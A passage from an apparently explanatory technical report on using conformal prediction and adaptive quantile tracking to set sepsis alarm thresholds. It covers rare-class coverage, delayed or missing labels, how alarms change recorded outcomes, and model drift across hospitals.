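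You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, give the general limit. If overall coverage is C and a share μ of patients have the rare outcome, coverage among those patients is at least

1 − (1 − C)/μ

With C = 0.95 and μ = 0.02, this lower bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee that any septic windows are covered. To be sure of covering 90% of them, the hospital could allow only 20 misses in 10,000 windows, which means overall coverage of 99.8%.

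The same problem shows up in practice. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) measured it on collections of chemical compounds with a 90% target. The rarer the class, the worse a shared threshold covered it:

| Share of compounds in the rarer class | Its coverage with one shared threshold | Its coverage with its own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% |
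| 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% |

The last row is for compounds that failed clinical trials because they were toxic. Each test set had only about 28 of these, so the 94.6% is imprecise, but the drop to 4.2% is far too large to be chance. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 datasets from finance, medicine and industry, where separate thresholds raised coverage of the rarer class by an average of 61.7 percentage points. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that melanoma could be under-covered in this way while harmless moles are over-covered.

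### One threshold for each outcome

The remedy is label-conditional coverage, which requires the target rate separately among septic and non-septic windows. The method, described in a textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, groups the calibration scores by true outcome and computes a threshold from each group. Because the new patient's outcome is unknown, the method tests both labels, comparing the score for "sepsis" with the threshold from septic cases and the score for "no sepsis" with the threshold from the others.

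*Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) puts the minimum number of calibration cases for each outcome at 1/α − 1, which is 19 septic cases for a 95% coverage target. With fewer, every prediction set must include "sepsis".

The next table applies a 95% coverage target for each outcome to the 10,000 windows. It assumes that the model has 80% sensitivity at a 10% false positive rate and that its scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for each outcome.

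| Prediction set | Septic windows | Non-septic windows | Share septic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No sepsis" only | 10 | 6,701 | 0.15% |
| Both | 53 | 2,609 | 2.0% |
| "Sepsis" only | 137 | 490 | 22% |

Only 10 septic windows now get "no sepsis" alone, but more than a quarter of all windows get both answers.

Singh and colleagues derive when it is worthwhile to have a human review such cases. Suppose a missed septic window is as bad as 30 false alarms. The best single alarm threshold for this model then gives about 40 misses and 980 false alarms. Acting only on single answers gives 10 misses and 490 false alarms, which saves the equivalent of 1,390 false alarms but requires 2,662 reviews. Even if the reviewers never make a mistake, this policy is better than the single threshold only if a review is less than about half as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm in a hospital is bad largely because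 staff must check a patient who turns out not to have sepsis, so the policy would probably be worse than the single threshold for this model.

### Coverage, sensitivity, predictive value and calibrated probability

In the table, if the hospital sounds an alarm whenever the set contains "sepsis", sensitivity equals coverage among septic windows, which is 95%. About 32% of non-septic windows also trigger an alarm, so only 190 of 3,289 alarms, or 6%, are right. If the hospital instead sounds an alarm only when the set contains "sepsis" and no other label, 22% of alarms are right, but sensitivity drops to 68%. Coverage is the same under both policies, so a hospital that reports coverage must also state which sets trigger an alarm.

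Neither version of positive predictive value is close to 95%. Coverage is calculated among patients with a known outcome, while positive predictive value is calculated among alarms, so it changes with how common sepsis is. If half as many windows were septic, coverage for each outcome would stay at 95%, but the share of "sepsis"-only sets that are right would fall from 22% to 12%. *Artificial intelligence in sepsis early prediction and diagnosis using unstructured data* simulated this effect for an algorithm that predicts sepsis 12 hours ahead. The algorithm's positive predictive value was 8.3% where 1.8% of patients had sepsis and 40% where 12% did.

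Coverage also differs from calibration. Risk scores are calibrated if 20% of the windows with a score of 0.2 turn out to be septic, and likewise for every other score. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Online Multivalid Learning*, point out that calibrated scores can also be uninformative, because a model that gives everyone the average risk is calibrated. A prediction set does not give the rate of sepsis at an individual score. If the odds in every calibrated risk score were multiplied by four, the scores would no longer be calibrated, but thresholds recomputed separately for each outcome would still give exactly the same sets, because the order of the scores would not change.

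### Tracking the alarm threshold

Quantile tracking can work separately for each outcome too. For the answer "sepsis", the rule is easiest to read in terms of the alarm threshold a, the lowest risk score at which "sepsis" enters the set. It equals 1 minus the threshold for septic cases. After each confirmed septic case, the update is

a_{n+1} = a_n − η(miss_n − α)

where miss_n is 1 if the risk score was below the alarm threshold and 0 otherwise, and n counts septic cases only. With a 90% sensitivity target and η = 0.05, a missed case lowers the alarm threshold by 0.045 and a caught case raises it by 0.005. Starting from 0.400, a miss followed by a catch takes it to 0.355 and then 0.360. Non-septic windows leave it unchanged. A second tracker can set the threshold for "no sepsis" in the same way, using only non-septic windows.

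*Conformal prediction set for time-series* (2022) describes a closely related method that keeps a moving collection of past scores for each outcome and updates each collection only when that outcome occurs.

The telescoping proof applies unchanged to the sequence of septic cases. After n of them, sensitivity is within (B + η)/(ηn) of the target. For a hospital with 200 cases a year, B = 1 and η = 0.05, the bound after one year is 1.05/(0.05 × 200), or 10.5 percentage points. With a 90% target, sensitivity is then guaranteed to be at least 79.5%. After five years the bound is 2.1 points. A tracker that uses every outcome on a 20-bed ward would reach 200 outcomes in ten hours.

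A learning rate of 0.2 would tighten the one-year bound to 3 points, but each missed case would then lower the alarm threshold by 0.18, which could set off a burst of alarms across the hospital. At the lower rate, the tracker responds slowly to drift. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, the alarm threshold would at first fall by an average of 0.01 per case, or about 0.04 a week. Delays in confirming cases would slow the response further.

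The hospital also has to decide what counts as a case. If each of the 200 patients contributes 12 septic windows, the tracker gets 2,400 outcomes a year and the bound shrinks to 0.9 points. But that guarantee applies to windows, not patients, and a single patient whom the model misses for 12 hours in a row would lower the alarm threshold by 0.54. Counting each patient once gives a looser guarantee about something clinicians care about more. Neither guarantee limits false alarms, which become more common if the model gets worse at telling septic patients from others.

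Splitting the data by class can also lower coverage for the common class. In *Reaching the Tail* (2026), a forecasting study with a 90% coverage target, running adaptive conformal inference separately for each class lowered coverage for forecasts six months ahead from 67.8% to 61.0%. The test period had 63 expansion months, the common class, and two rare-event months. With a shared threshold, large errors from other periods had kept the intervals wide. Splitting the data removed those errors from the calibration for expansion months.

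### Controlling other losses

A missed case is not the only thing a hospital might want to limit. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extend the update to any bounded loss:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ(l_t − r)

Here l_t is the latest loss, r is the target average loss, γ is the learning rate, and a larger θ gives larger sets. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is quantile tracking with r = α.

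The loss could also depend on how late an alarm comes. A hospital might assign a loss of 0 to an alarm at least four hours before onset, 0.5 to a later alarm and 1 to no alarm. With r = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, these losses would change θ by −0.01, +0.015 and +0.04, respectively.

The theorem requires, at every step, that the full set have a loss below r and the empty set a loss above r. Patients who arrive less than four hours before onset break this condition, because even a permanent alarm would leave them with a loss of 0.5. The hospital would have to exclude them from the updates.

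Controlling the miss rate can cause a similar problem. Suppose the hospital assigns a loss of 1 to a missed septic window and 0 to everything else, sets r = 0.1, and updates after every window. An empty set has no loss in a non-septic window, so the condition fails. If 2% of windows are septic, the average loss can't exceed 0.02, so θ keeps falling until every septic window is missed. Setting r = 0.002 would correspond to 90% sensitivity, but only while the septic share stays at 2%. If it dropped to 1%, the same r would allow 20% of septic windows to be missed. Counting the loss only over septic cases avoids this problem and gives the alarm threshold update above.

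The paper's main text gives the bound on the average loss as C/T, where C depends on the range of θ and the size of the losses. But the update rule implies a bound of C/(γT), which is 20 times as large when γ = 0.05.

Feldman and colleagues' method can also control several losses at once, with a separate θ for each. They tested this with a neural network that estimated the distance of every pixel in a road scene. When they controlled only the share of pixels outside their intervals, the centre of the image was poorly covered in 17% of frames. Adding a 10% limit on such frames reduced their share to 9.9%. Overall pixel coverage rose to 85.6%, above its 80% target, so the intervals were larger than that target alone required.

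Online conformal prediction can't guarantee both high sensitivity and few false alarms. The theorem for several losses requires the full set, which contains both "sepsis" and "no sepsis", to satisfy every limit. But a set that always includes "sepsis" makes every non-septic window a false alarm. A weak model may have no alarm threshold that meets both limits, so no update rule can guarantee them.

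Another loss in the paper counts how many misses have occurred in a row. With 10 misses in 100 outcomes, coverage is 90%, but this loss averages 0.1 if the misses are spread out and 0.55 if they are all consecutive. On five datasets, including electricity use and road traffic, ordinary tracking reached 90% coverage, but its misses tended to cluster. Directly controlling the count reduced the clustering and kept coverage valid. Such a loss would suit hourly sepsis scores, where a model can misjudge the same patient for many hours, but the paper has no clinical experiments.

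All these guarantees concern the long-run average. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims to keep the risk within its limit with high probability in systems whose decisions change the data they receive. One of its three tasks is breast cancer diagnosis.

### Guarantees for groups of patients

A hospital may also want 90% coverage among patients over 75, or among those in intensive care. Gupta and colleagues note that running a separate method for each group gives conflicting answers for someone who belongs to several groups.

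Ramalingam and colleagues solve this by giving each group its own number and setting a patient's threshold to the sum of the numbers for the groups that include the patient. If the number is 0.60 for everyone, 0.10 for the over-75s and 0.05 for intensive care, an 80-year-old in intensive care has a threshold of 0.75. With η = 0.05 and a 10% error target, a miss on this patient raises each of the three numbers by 0.045, so the next such patient's threshold is 0.885.

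If all the coefficients start at zero, the coverage error in a group is at most the largest absolute value among the coefficients, divided by η times the number of windows in that group. With η = 0.05, a largest absolute value of 0.7 and 200 windows, the error is at most 7 percentage points. Ramalingam and colleagues' square-root limit on coefficient growth also applies, but in their experiments with yes-or-no groups the coefficients stayed well below it.

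*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard, requiring correct coverage within each group and also within each narrow band of threshold values. This rules out mixing full and empty sets to reach the target. The paper's method, MVP, tallies coverage errors for every combination of group and band. For each new patient, it combines the tallies of the patient's groups and looks for two neighbouring bands, one with too much coverage so far and one with too little. It then randomly picks a threshold just below or just above the boundary between them, with probabilities that balance the errors.

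The coverage error for a combination shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is its number of windows. For 200 windows, that is about 7 percentage points before including the theorem's constants, which grow with the number of groups and bands. The guarantee also requires that many scores don't share the same value.

In one experiment, Bastani and colleagues added different amounts of noise to share returns in 20 overlapping groups of trading days. Unlike adaptive conformal inference, MVP met its coverage target in every group. Bastani and colleagues also presented the days in order of score, as an opponent might. Adaptive conformal inference then gave the widest possible interval on most days, while MVP's thresholds followed the scores.

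"Septic patients" can't be one of these groups, because the method needs a patient's groups when it makes the prediction, before the outcome is known. Label-conditional methods avoid this problem by testing each possible outcome, sepsis or no sepsis, against its own threshold.

### Low-risk patients who die

Coverage can meet the target for each outcome and still fall short in a group of patients. The clearest evidence comes from the September 2026 study by You and colleagues, who predicted death in hospital from data on the first day of intensive care. They used the nonconformity score above and a 90% target. Their datasets were eICU, with 106,488 records from 82 US hospitals, and MIMIC-IV, with 58,879 patients from six care units of one hospital. Each of many repetitions used separate hospitals or units for training, choosing the groups, calibration and testing. Calibration was static,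 with each threshold set once and never updated.

Hospitals differ in what they record, so You and colleagues mainly asked whether to calibrate separately for patients with and without a certain measurement, such as urine output. Separate calibration brought coverage in the two groups closer to target in all six combinations of dataset and model, by a median of 1.9 percentage points. But when they analyzed the eICU hospitals one by one, the gain shrank for all three models and became a loss for one, though that loss could be due to chance.

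One reason is that errors cancel out when hospitals are pooled. Suppose coverage at one hospital is 80% for patients with the measurement and 100% for those without it, and a second hospital of the same size and mix has the reverse. Pooled coverage is 90% in both groups, but neither hospital has 90% coverage in either group.

With one threshold for everyone, a boosted-tree model covered 89.5% of eICU patients but only 15.5% of those who died. Logistic regression, which was trained with extra weight on deaths, unlike the tree model, ranked patients about equally well (AUROC 0.879 against 0.884) and covered 88.8% of deaths. You et al. then multiplied the tree model's predicted odds by 1/4 or by 4 and recalibrated within the measurement groups. Coverage of deaths fell from 16.1% to 2.4% with the smaller multiplier and rose to 59.3% with the larger, while overall coverage stayed between 89.4%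 and 89.6%. Coverage of deaths therefore depends heavily on the scale of the probabilities when both outcomes share thresholds.

The next table shows what happened when they calibrated the tree model by outcome, by thirds of predicted risk, or by both together.

| Data and calibration | Coverage of all patients | Coverage of deaths | Coverage of deaths in the lowest risk third | Patients given both answers |
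|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, by outcome | 89.7% | 90.3% | 0.0% | 24.6% |
| eICU, by risk | 90.0% | 51.2% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| eICU, by both | 90.0% | 90.8% | 91.6% | 63.7% |
| MIMIC-IV, by outcome | 87.1% | 91.0% | 1.5% | 28.4% |
| MIMIC-IV, by risk | 90.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% | 15.5% |
| MIMIC-IV, by both | 89.5% | 90.6% | 89.2% | 61.1% |

Calibrating by outcome alone sets one alarm threshold for death. In eICU, this covered every death in the highest-risk third and none in the lowest, where all the risk scores were too low to reach the threshold. Calibrating by both outcome and risk third gave each third its own threshold and raised coverage in the lowest third from 0% to 91.6%. Total coverage of deaths hardly changed, because coverage in the highest third fell from 100% to 90.6%.

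To reach that coverage, the method gave both answers for nearly two thirds of patients. The model can't predict which low-risk patients will die, so covering nine tenths of those deaths means including "death" for most patients in the group. The benefit is doubtful, since a hospital can hardly act on a warning that applies to so many people. The estimates are also rough, because the lowest-risk third of each eICU test set contained only 23 to 60 deaths, and coverage ranged from 83% to 100% between repetitions.

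An online version would need far more data. About 2% of the eICU deaths were in the lowest risk third. If septic cases were distributed similarly, a hospital with 200 cases a year would see about four in that third. A tracker with η = 0.05 would then need some 50 years of data to guarantee that sensitivity in that third is within 10.5 percentage points of the target.

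## What happens when outcomes arrive late, are missing or are changed by treatment?

The coverage proof for quantile tracking assumes that the tracker receives each outcome before it makes the next prediction. On hospital wards, outcomes seldom arrive that quickly. If a model predicts whether sepsis will occur within 12 hours, a window without sepsis can't be labeled until the 12 hours have passed. Labels based on charts take longer. Under COMPOSER's time limits for cultures and antibiotics, a label can take about six days to become final.

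### How delay loosens the bound

Suppose the tracker makes up to d further predictions before an outcome arrives, and updates its threshold when each outcome arrives. Once the threshold reaches the largest possible score, B, every new prediction set covers its outcome. But the outcomes of up to d earlier predictions are still pending, and each one that turns out to be a miss raises the threshold further. Counting the update that took it past B, the threshold can rise to B + (d + 1)η(1 − α). Similarly, it can fall to −(d + 1)ηα.

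To bound the error rate, imagine a second threshold, v, that receives every update at once. It differs from the real threshold only by the pending updates, so it is at most dη(1 − α) higher. When v reaches B + dη(1 − α), the real threshold is at least B, so the next set covers its outcome and v falls. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so v stays within a range of width B + (d + 1)η. Its updates telescope over all T outcomes, including those still pending, and the share of misses therefore differs from α by at most

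(B/η + d + 1) / T

*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) gives the same bound for delays that vary from one prediction to the next, as long as none exceeds d.

For sepsis scores with η = 0.05, the permitted excess is 21 misses without delay, 33 with a delay of 12 predictions and 93 with a delay of 72. After 1,000 outcomes, these excesses equal 2.1, 3.3 and 9.3 percentage points in the miss rate.

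*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* analyses a different rule, which corrects the level used for the original prediction rather than the latest level. With a delay of 12 steps, the levels at steps 1, 13 and 25 belong to one chain, and those at steps 2, 14 and 26 belong to another. The method is therefore equivalent to 12 separate trackers, each updated with one outcome in 12. Its bound on excess misses grows in proportion to the delay. At this delay, with γ = 0.05 and a 10% target, the bound allows 228 misses above the target, about seven times as many as for a single threshold with delayed updates.

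The effect of a delay depends on how long old errors remain informative, so the same paper divides the delay by the time over which errors stay correlated. If a model's errors have a correlation of 0.95 from one hour to the next, and the correlation decays at a constant rate, it falls to 0.54 after 12 hours and 0.025 after 72. In simulations with this kind of dependence, the ratio explained the quality of the intervals well. It explained less when only the size of the errors persisted or when the data switched between regimes. A tracker that receives chart labels three days late could still follow a change that unfolds over a season, but not one that comes and goes within a day.

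### Twenty patients at once

A 20-bed ward scores 20 patients every hour with the same threshold. With a 12-hour delay, 240 predictions from earlier hours are pending, plus up to 19 from the current hour, so d is 259 and the permitted excess is 280 misses. After 10,000 predictions, or about three weeks, that excess adds up to 2.8 percentage points to the miss rate, which seems tolerable.

The threshold itself may behave much worse, even while the long-run guarantee holds. Suppose it stands at 0.6 when a change in laboratory equipment raises the miss rate from 10% to 50%, and a threshold of 0.8 would restore coverage. Outcomes arrive 12 hours late, so the threshold doesn't respond until then. Each hour's 20 outcomes then raise it by 0.4 on average. One hour's outcomes would be more than enough, but the ward has already made 12 hours of predictions with the old threshold, and their outcomes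 raise it by 4.8 in total, to 5.4. Every set now contains both "sepsis" and "no sepsis". Covered outcomes lower the threshold by only 0.1 per hour, so it takes 44 hours to return to 1. It then falls by another 1.2, to about −0.2, because all the outcomes still pending come from sets that contained both labels. At that threshold every set is empty, and the cycle starts again.

The remedy for delayed outcomes is a smaller learning rate, η. For evenly spread scores, a standard stability condition for delayed feedback is that η times the number of pending outcomes must stay below about 1.6. With 240 pending outcomes, η must be below 0.0065.

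Wang and colleagues propose a similar remedy for sequential decisions, where one round can contain many predictions (such as those for 12 air-quality stations or a day's consumer complaints). They average the updates within each round and cap the learning rate at 0.5/D, where D is the delay in rounds. They call the cap a tuning heuristic. With hourly rounds and a 12-hour delay, the cap is 0.042 per round, or about 0.002 per patient on a full ward. In the example above, the 12 hours of old predictions would then raise the threshold by 0.2, which is, by coincidence, exactly the increase required.

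A slower tracker has a looser guarantee. Wang and colleagues prove that after R rounds the average error rate is within

(1/η + 2P × max(α, 1 − α)) / R

of the target, where P is the largest number of rounds pending at any time, including the current one. With η = 0.042 and P = 13, this is about 9.5 points after 500 hours. The average also counts every hour equally, so a patient in an hour with five patients has four times the weight of a patient in an hour with 20.

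Delay does less harm to a tracker that counts only septic cases. A hospital with 200 cases a year would typically have three or four awaiting confirmation, even if confirmation took six days. With five pending, the bound after a year rises from 10.5 to 13 points.

### One tracker per patient or one for the hospital

Coverage is an average over steps, so its meaning depends on which steps the hospital puts into one sequence. A separate tracker for each patient could learn that the model is always too optimistic about that person, but its guarantee is loose over a single stay. With 72 hourly windows, a learning rate of η = 0.05 and no label delay, the patient's error rate can differ from the target by up to 0.29, so at a 10% target it could be anything from 0% to 39%. A 12-hour delay raises this bound to 0.46. If labels take 72 hours, the stay ends before the first update. A much larger learning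 rate would tighten the bound, but the patient's prediction sets would then jump between full and empty.

Separate trackers can still perform better than their guarantee. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* tested them on the electricity use of 120 households, with about 120 known outcomes for each, as many as a five-day hospital stay would give. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of outcomes overall but only 64.6% in the worst-covered tenth of households. Giving each household its own error level raised the second figure to 83.6%, and also giving more weight to similar households raised it to 85.8%. However, the method needs the other households' outcomes before it predicts for the target household, and on a ward the other patients' outcomes arrive just as late.

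One tracker for the whole hospital collects thousands of steps a week, but its guarantee does not apply to any particular patient. Long stays also dominate the hospital-wide average. Suppose 90 patients stay for 24 hours and 10 stay for 20 days. The 10 long stays produce 4,800 of the 6,960 hourly windows, or 69%. If coverage is 98% in those windows and exactly 90% across the hospital, it is only about 72% for the other 90 patients. Averaged over patients, coverage is about 75%.

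Weights can correct this if the hospital fixes them when it makes each prediction. Multiplying each update by a weight w counts each miss w times in the telescoping sum, so the guarantee applies to the weighted average. Dividing each update by the patient's length of stay would treat all patients equally, but the hospital does not know that length in advance. It could instead give a patient's k-th window a weight of 1/k. The ten long stays then have 17% of the total weight, but windows in the second and third weeks, when a patient may catch an infection in hospital, hardly count.

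### Outcomes that never arrive

Some outcomes never arrive. When a patient goes home or moves to another hospital, up to 12 windows have no label, which is half the windows in a 24-hour stay. Other outcomes are known only for patients whom someone decided to test.

If the tracker skips missing outcomes, its guarantee applies only to the outcomes it saw. Suppose a hospital sees 80% of outcomes, and the prediction sets fail to cover 10% of those. The overall error rate is then between 8%, if the sets covered every unseen outcome, and 28%, if they covered none. The panel data paper proves that no amount of such data can narrow this range. The error rate among seen outcomes matches the overall rate if outcomes go missing completely at random, meaning that the chance of seeing an outcome doesn't depend on anything about the patient. Few hospitals could assume this, because doctors order tests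 for people who look ill.

A weaker assumption suffices if the hospital knows the probability p_t of seeing each outcome. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed intermittent quantile tracking for robots that learn from a person's occasional corrections. The tracker skips unseen outcomes and divides every other update by p_t:

q_{t+1} = q_t + (η/p_t)(err_t − α)

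Suppose half of a hospital's patients look ill, and doctors test 80% of them but only 20% of the other half. The model misses 5% of outcomes in the first half and 30% in the second. Among tested patients the miss rate is (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 10%, so an ordinary tracker does not raise the threshold. The true rate across all patients is 17.5%. Dividing by p_t counts each tested patient in the first half as 1.25 patients and each in the second half as five, which recovers the true rate, and the threshold rises.

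The probability that a patient is tested may depend on the patient's measurements and on past data but, given these, must not depend on the unseen outcome. A doctor who orders a test because the patient looks grey, but doesn't record the patient's appearance, breaks this condition. The probability must also be above zero for everyone, because weighting cannot represent kinds of patients who are never tested.

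Zhao and colleagues' bound can't hold on every run, as they state it, because a tracker that happens to see no outcomes for 50 steps could miss all 50. Wang and Simeone state a sound version for the expected error rate. With a constant p, the expected share of misses is within (B/η + 1/p)/T of the target. At η = 0.05 and p = 0.1, this is 3 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes. By a rough calculation, individual runs vary around the expected rate with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. In tests on share prices with 10% of the outcomes visible, dividing by p_t made the intervals much wider at a high learning rate, but small and medium rates kept them narrow with about the desired coverage.

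The easiest way for a hospital to know p_t is to set it. It could, for example, pick 5% of windows at random for careful chart review and update only on those. Reviewers have limited time, and Wang and Simeone consider a system that can follow only K pending predictions at once. Their method chooses at random which ones to follow and weights the results to account for that choice. If up to 240 further predictions are made before each outcome arrives, and the record contains 100,000 predictions, following only six at a time gives an expected error within 3.7 points of the target, compared with 0.3 points for following them all. They tested the method on medical images of tumours, among other data, but simulated the delays.

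### When the prediction decides what is seen

Sometimes the prediction set determines whether the outcome becomes known. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) studies the case in which the true label appears only if the set contains it, so a missing label means that the set missed. The method picks a threshold at random from a fixed list, favouring those that have done well. A miss also shows that every stricter threshold would have missed, so the method uses it to evaluate those thresholds too.

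Earlier work on this kind of feedback required independent data from one distribution. Yang and colleagues allow the data to be chosen by an opponent who reacts to past predictions, and state that with high probability the error rate exceeds the target by an amount that shrinks to zero. But their proof has a gap. It bounds the excess by the average regret plus a remainder that they treat as vanishing, and one part of that remainder equals the excess itself. With a 10% target and a 20% error rate, for example, that part is 0.1 × 0.2 × (0.9/0.1 − 0.8/0.2) = 0.1, which is the full excess. The theorem therefore ensures coverage only if the excess is already known to shrink, and the evidence for that is experimental. On photographs whose scores changed over time, the method approached its target, but with larger prediction sets than a method that saw every label.

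Ordinary quantile tracking needs to know only whether each prediction set missed the true outcome, so it keeps its full guarantee when that is the only feedback. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) also distinguishes this feedback from seeing the score. But a hospital often can't tell whether a set missed. If the set contains only "no sepsis" and nobody tests the patient, a missed case looks the same as a correct prediction.

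*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a prediction reveals nothing about the true label. In each round, the method randomly chooses either to output a prediction set or to look up the true label. Over T rounds, it looks up the label in a share T^(−1/3) of them, which is 10% for 1,000 rounds and 1% for a million.

Each lookup shows how every threshold would have done in that round. A threshold gets a reward of at least β if its set covers the outcome, more if the threshold is tight, and nothing if it misses. The full set always covers the outcome, so it gets β every round. A method whose total reward is close to the best threshold's must therefore have coverage close to β or higher. With 20 candidate thresholds, the paper's regret bound limits the shortfall in expected coverage to 4.5 percentage points below β over a million rounds,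 but only to 22 points over 8,000. This calculation counts lookups as misses, which is stricter than a hospital needs because the model can still score a patient whose chart is reviewed.

Skalse and colleagues also assume that outcomes are fixed in advance, regardless of what the method predicts. A sepsis alarm is meant to prompt treatment that changes the outcome, so this assumption fails when the alarm works as intended.

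### When an alarm changes the label

The guarantee for quantile tracking holds even when the predictions affect the outcomes, but it applies only to the recorded labels. An alarm can make those labels differ from the patient's illness in two opposite ways.

An alarm can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event, which lowers the model's recorded sensitivity. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis, the model flags 90 of them, and early treatment prevents sepsis in half of those. Of the 55 recorded cases, the model flagged 45, so recorded sensitivity is 82% rather than 90%. A tracker with a 90% target responds by lowering the alarm threshold. If treatment keeps preventing half of the flagged cases, recorded sensitivity reaches 90% only when true sensitivity is about 95%, and staff get more false alarms as a result. If treatment prevented every flagged case, all recorded cases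 would be misses, so recorded sensitivity would be 0% and the tracker would lower the threshold until the system flagged everyone.

An alarm can also create the label, because it prompts clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that count as suspected infection. Suppose again that there are 100 septic patients, but the model flags only 70, and 15 of the 30 it misses are never cultured and so are not recorded as septic. Clinicians also respond to false alarms by treating 65 patients who have no infection but whose SOFA scores rose for other reasons, and the record counts them as septic. It now shows 150 cases, 135 of them flagged. The recorded sensitivity is exactly 90%, so the tracker makes no adjustment, even though the true sensitivity is 70%.

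Both effects can occur in the same hospital, so we can't tell whether the recorded coverage is too high or too low. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) deals with wrong reports of coverage in general, but not with treatment as their cause. If a share c of the reports is wrong, the true error rate is within c of the recorded one. This bound assumes that both rates are for the same patients, which isn't true in the second example.

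### Withholding some alarms

The cleanest way to learn what would have happened without an alarm is to withhold it. Before launch, a hospital can run the model silently, with staff unable to see the risk scores. This raises little ethical concern because nobody loses an alarm they would otherwise have had. The label still misses septic patients whom nobody cultures, but the model does not affect which patients these are. The silent period ends at launch, when the alarms start to change the data. Keeping one ward silent for longer helps only if its patients resemble those elsewhere.

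Randomly silencing some alarms continues the comparison after launch. When a patient first crosses the alarm threshold, there is a small probability p that the system suppresses all of that patient's alarms. Clinicians still give their usual care. The tracker then targets 90% sensitivity among patients who would develop sepsis without an alarm. It uses every sepsis case that stayed below the threshold, because those patients had no alarm anyway. Among cases that crossed the threshold, it uses only the silenced ones and divides their updates by p. With η = 0.05 and p = 0.05, a missed case lowers the alarm threshold by 0.045 as before, and a silenced case raises it by 0.005/0.05 = 0.1.

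The next table applies this to a hospital with 200 such patients a year and 90% sensitivity. The bound is on the expected sensitivity, and the last column roughly estimates how far the sensitivity in a single year may differ from it by chance.

| Share silenced | Septic patients who lose an alarm each year | Bound after one year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 15.5 points | 6.7 points |
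| 5% | 9 | 11.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 20% | 36 | 10.7 points | 1.3 points |

If no alarms were silenced and the alarms had no effect on the labels, the bound would be 10.5 points, so silencing 5% weakens it only slightly. The harm to patients depends on how well the alarms work. If treatment after an alarm prevents half of the cases, silencing alarms for nine patients leads to four or five additional cases of sepsis a year. A hospital can justify this while it is unsure whether the alarms help, provided it has ethical review and a stopping rule, as in any randomised trial. Silencing becomes harder to justify as evidence of benefit accumulates, and by then the labels are also at their most distorted.

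If alarms were silenced only for patients just above the threshold, the patients at highest risk would still get theirs. But p would then be zero for everyone further above the threshold, so the tracker would need an assumption about how many of them would have become septic without an alarm.

Causal adjustment works without silencing alerts. The hospital uses its records to estimate how likely clinicians were to treat each flagged patient, then weights the untreated patients so that they also represent the treated ones. The formula is the same as for intermittent tracking, except that p_t is now the estimated probability that a patient went untreated. Suppose 100 flagged patients have identical charts and clinicians treat 90 of them. Each of the ten untreated patients then counts as ten patients. If one of them develops sepsis, the hospital estimates that ten of the 100 would have done so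 without treatment. But perhaps clinicians left those ten untreated because they looked well, and half of the other 90 would have developed sepsis without treatment. The correct number would then be 46, the 45 from the treated group plus the one observed case. The hospital could not detect this error from the charts. The method also can't be used if clinicians treat every flagged patient, because it needs outcomes from untreated ones.

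## Can a moving threshold repair a model that has drifted, and what should be monitored beside it?

A moving threshold can bring a drifted model's sensitivity back to its target, but it can't improve the model's ability to distinguish septic patients from others. If drift has damaged that ability, restoring sensitivity causes more false alarms. How many more depends on how drift affects real sepsis models.

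### How far sepsis models drift

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, measured drift over a decade in the intensive care units of one Boston hospital. They trained neural networks on admissions from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on admissions up to 2019. The sepsis models predicted, four hours after admission, whether the patient would develop sepsis within seven days. On 2017–2019 admissions, the AUROC of the sepsis model trained on 2008–2010 data was 0.090 below that of a model trained on 2017–2019 data. Models for death, long stays and ventilation drifted less.

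Guo and colleagues also worked out what this means for 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, if the hospital acts on every predicted risk above 10%.

| Training years | Test years | Sensitivity | Septic patients missed, of 11 | False alarms, of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 65% | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 57% | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 76% | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 61% | 4 | 23 |

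The old model got worse, missing one more patient and raising seven more false alarms. A misplaced alarm threshold alone would have made one kind of error more common and the other less common. The decline is close to a worst case, since nobody updated the model for most of a decade. The records give dates only in three-year groups, so the study can't show how quickly the model got worse.

A hospital that adopts a model trained elsewhere faces a similar loss on the first day. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) used 216,536 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, eICU and HiRID, which comes from one Swiss hospital. The table gives AUROCs for the paper's convolutional network, the architecture that transferred best.

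| Trained on, used on | Imported model | Local model, 5% of local data | Local model, all local data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, HiRID | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.748 |
| eICU, HiRID | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.748 |
| HiRID, MIMIC-IV | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| HiRID, eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.702 |

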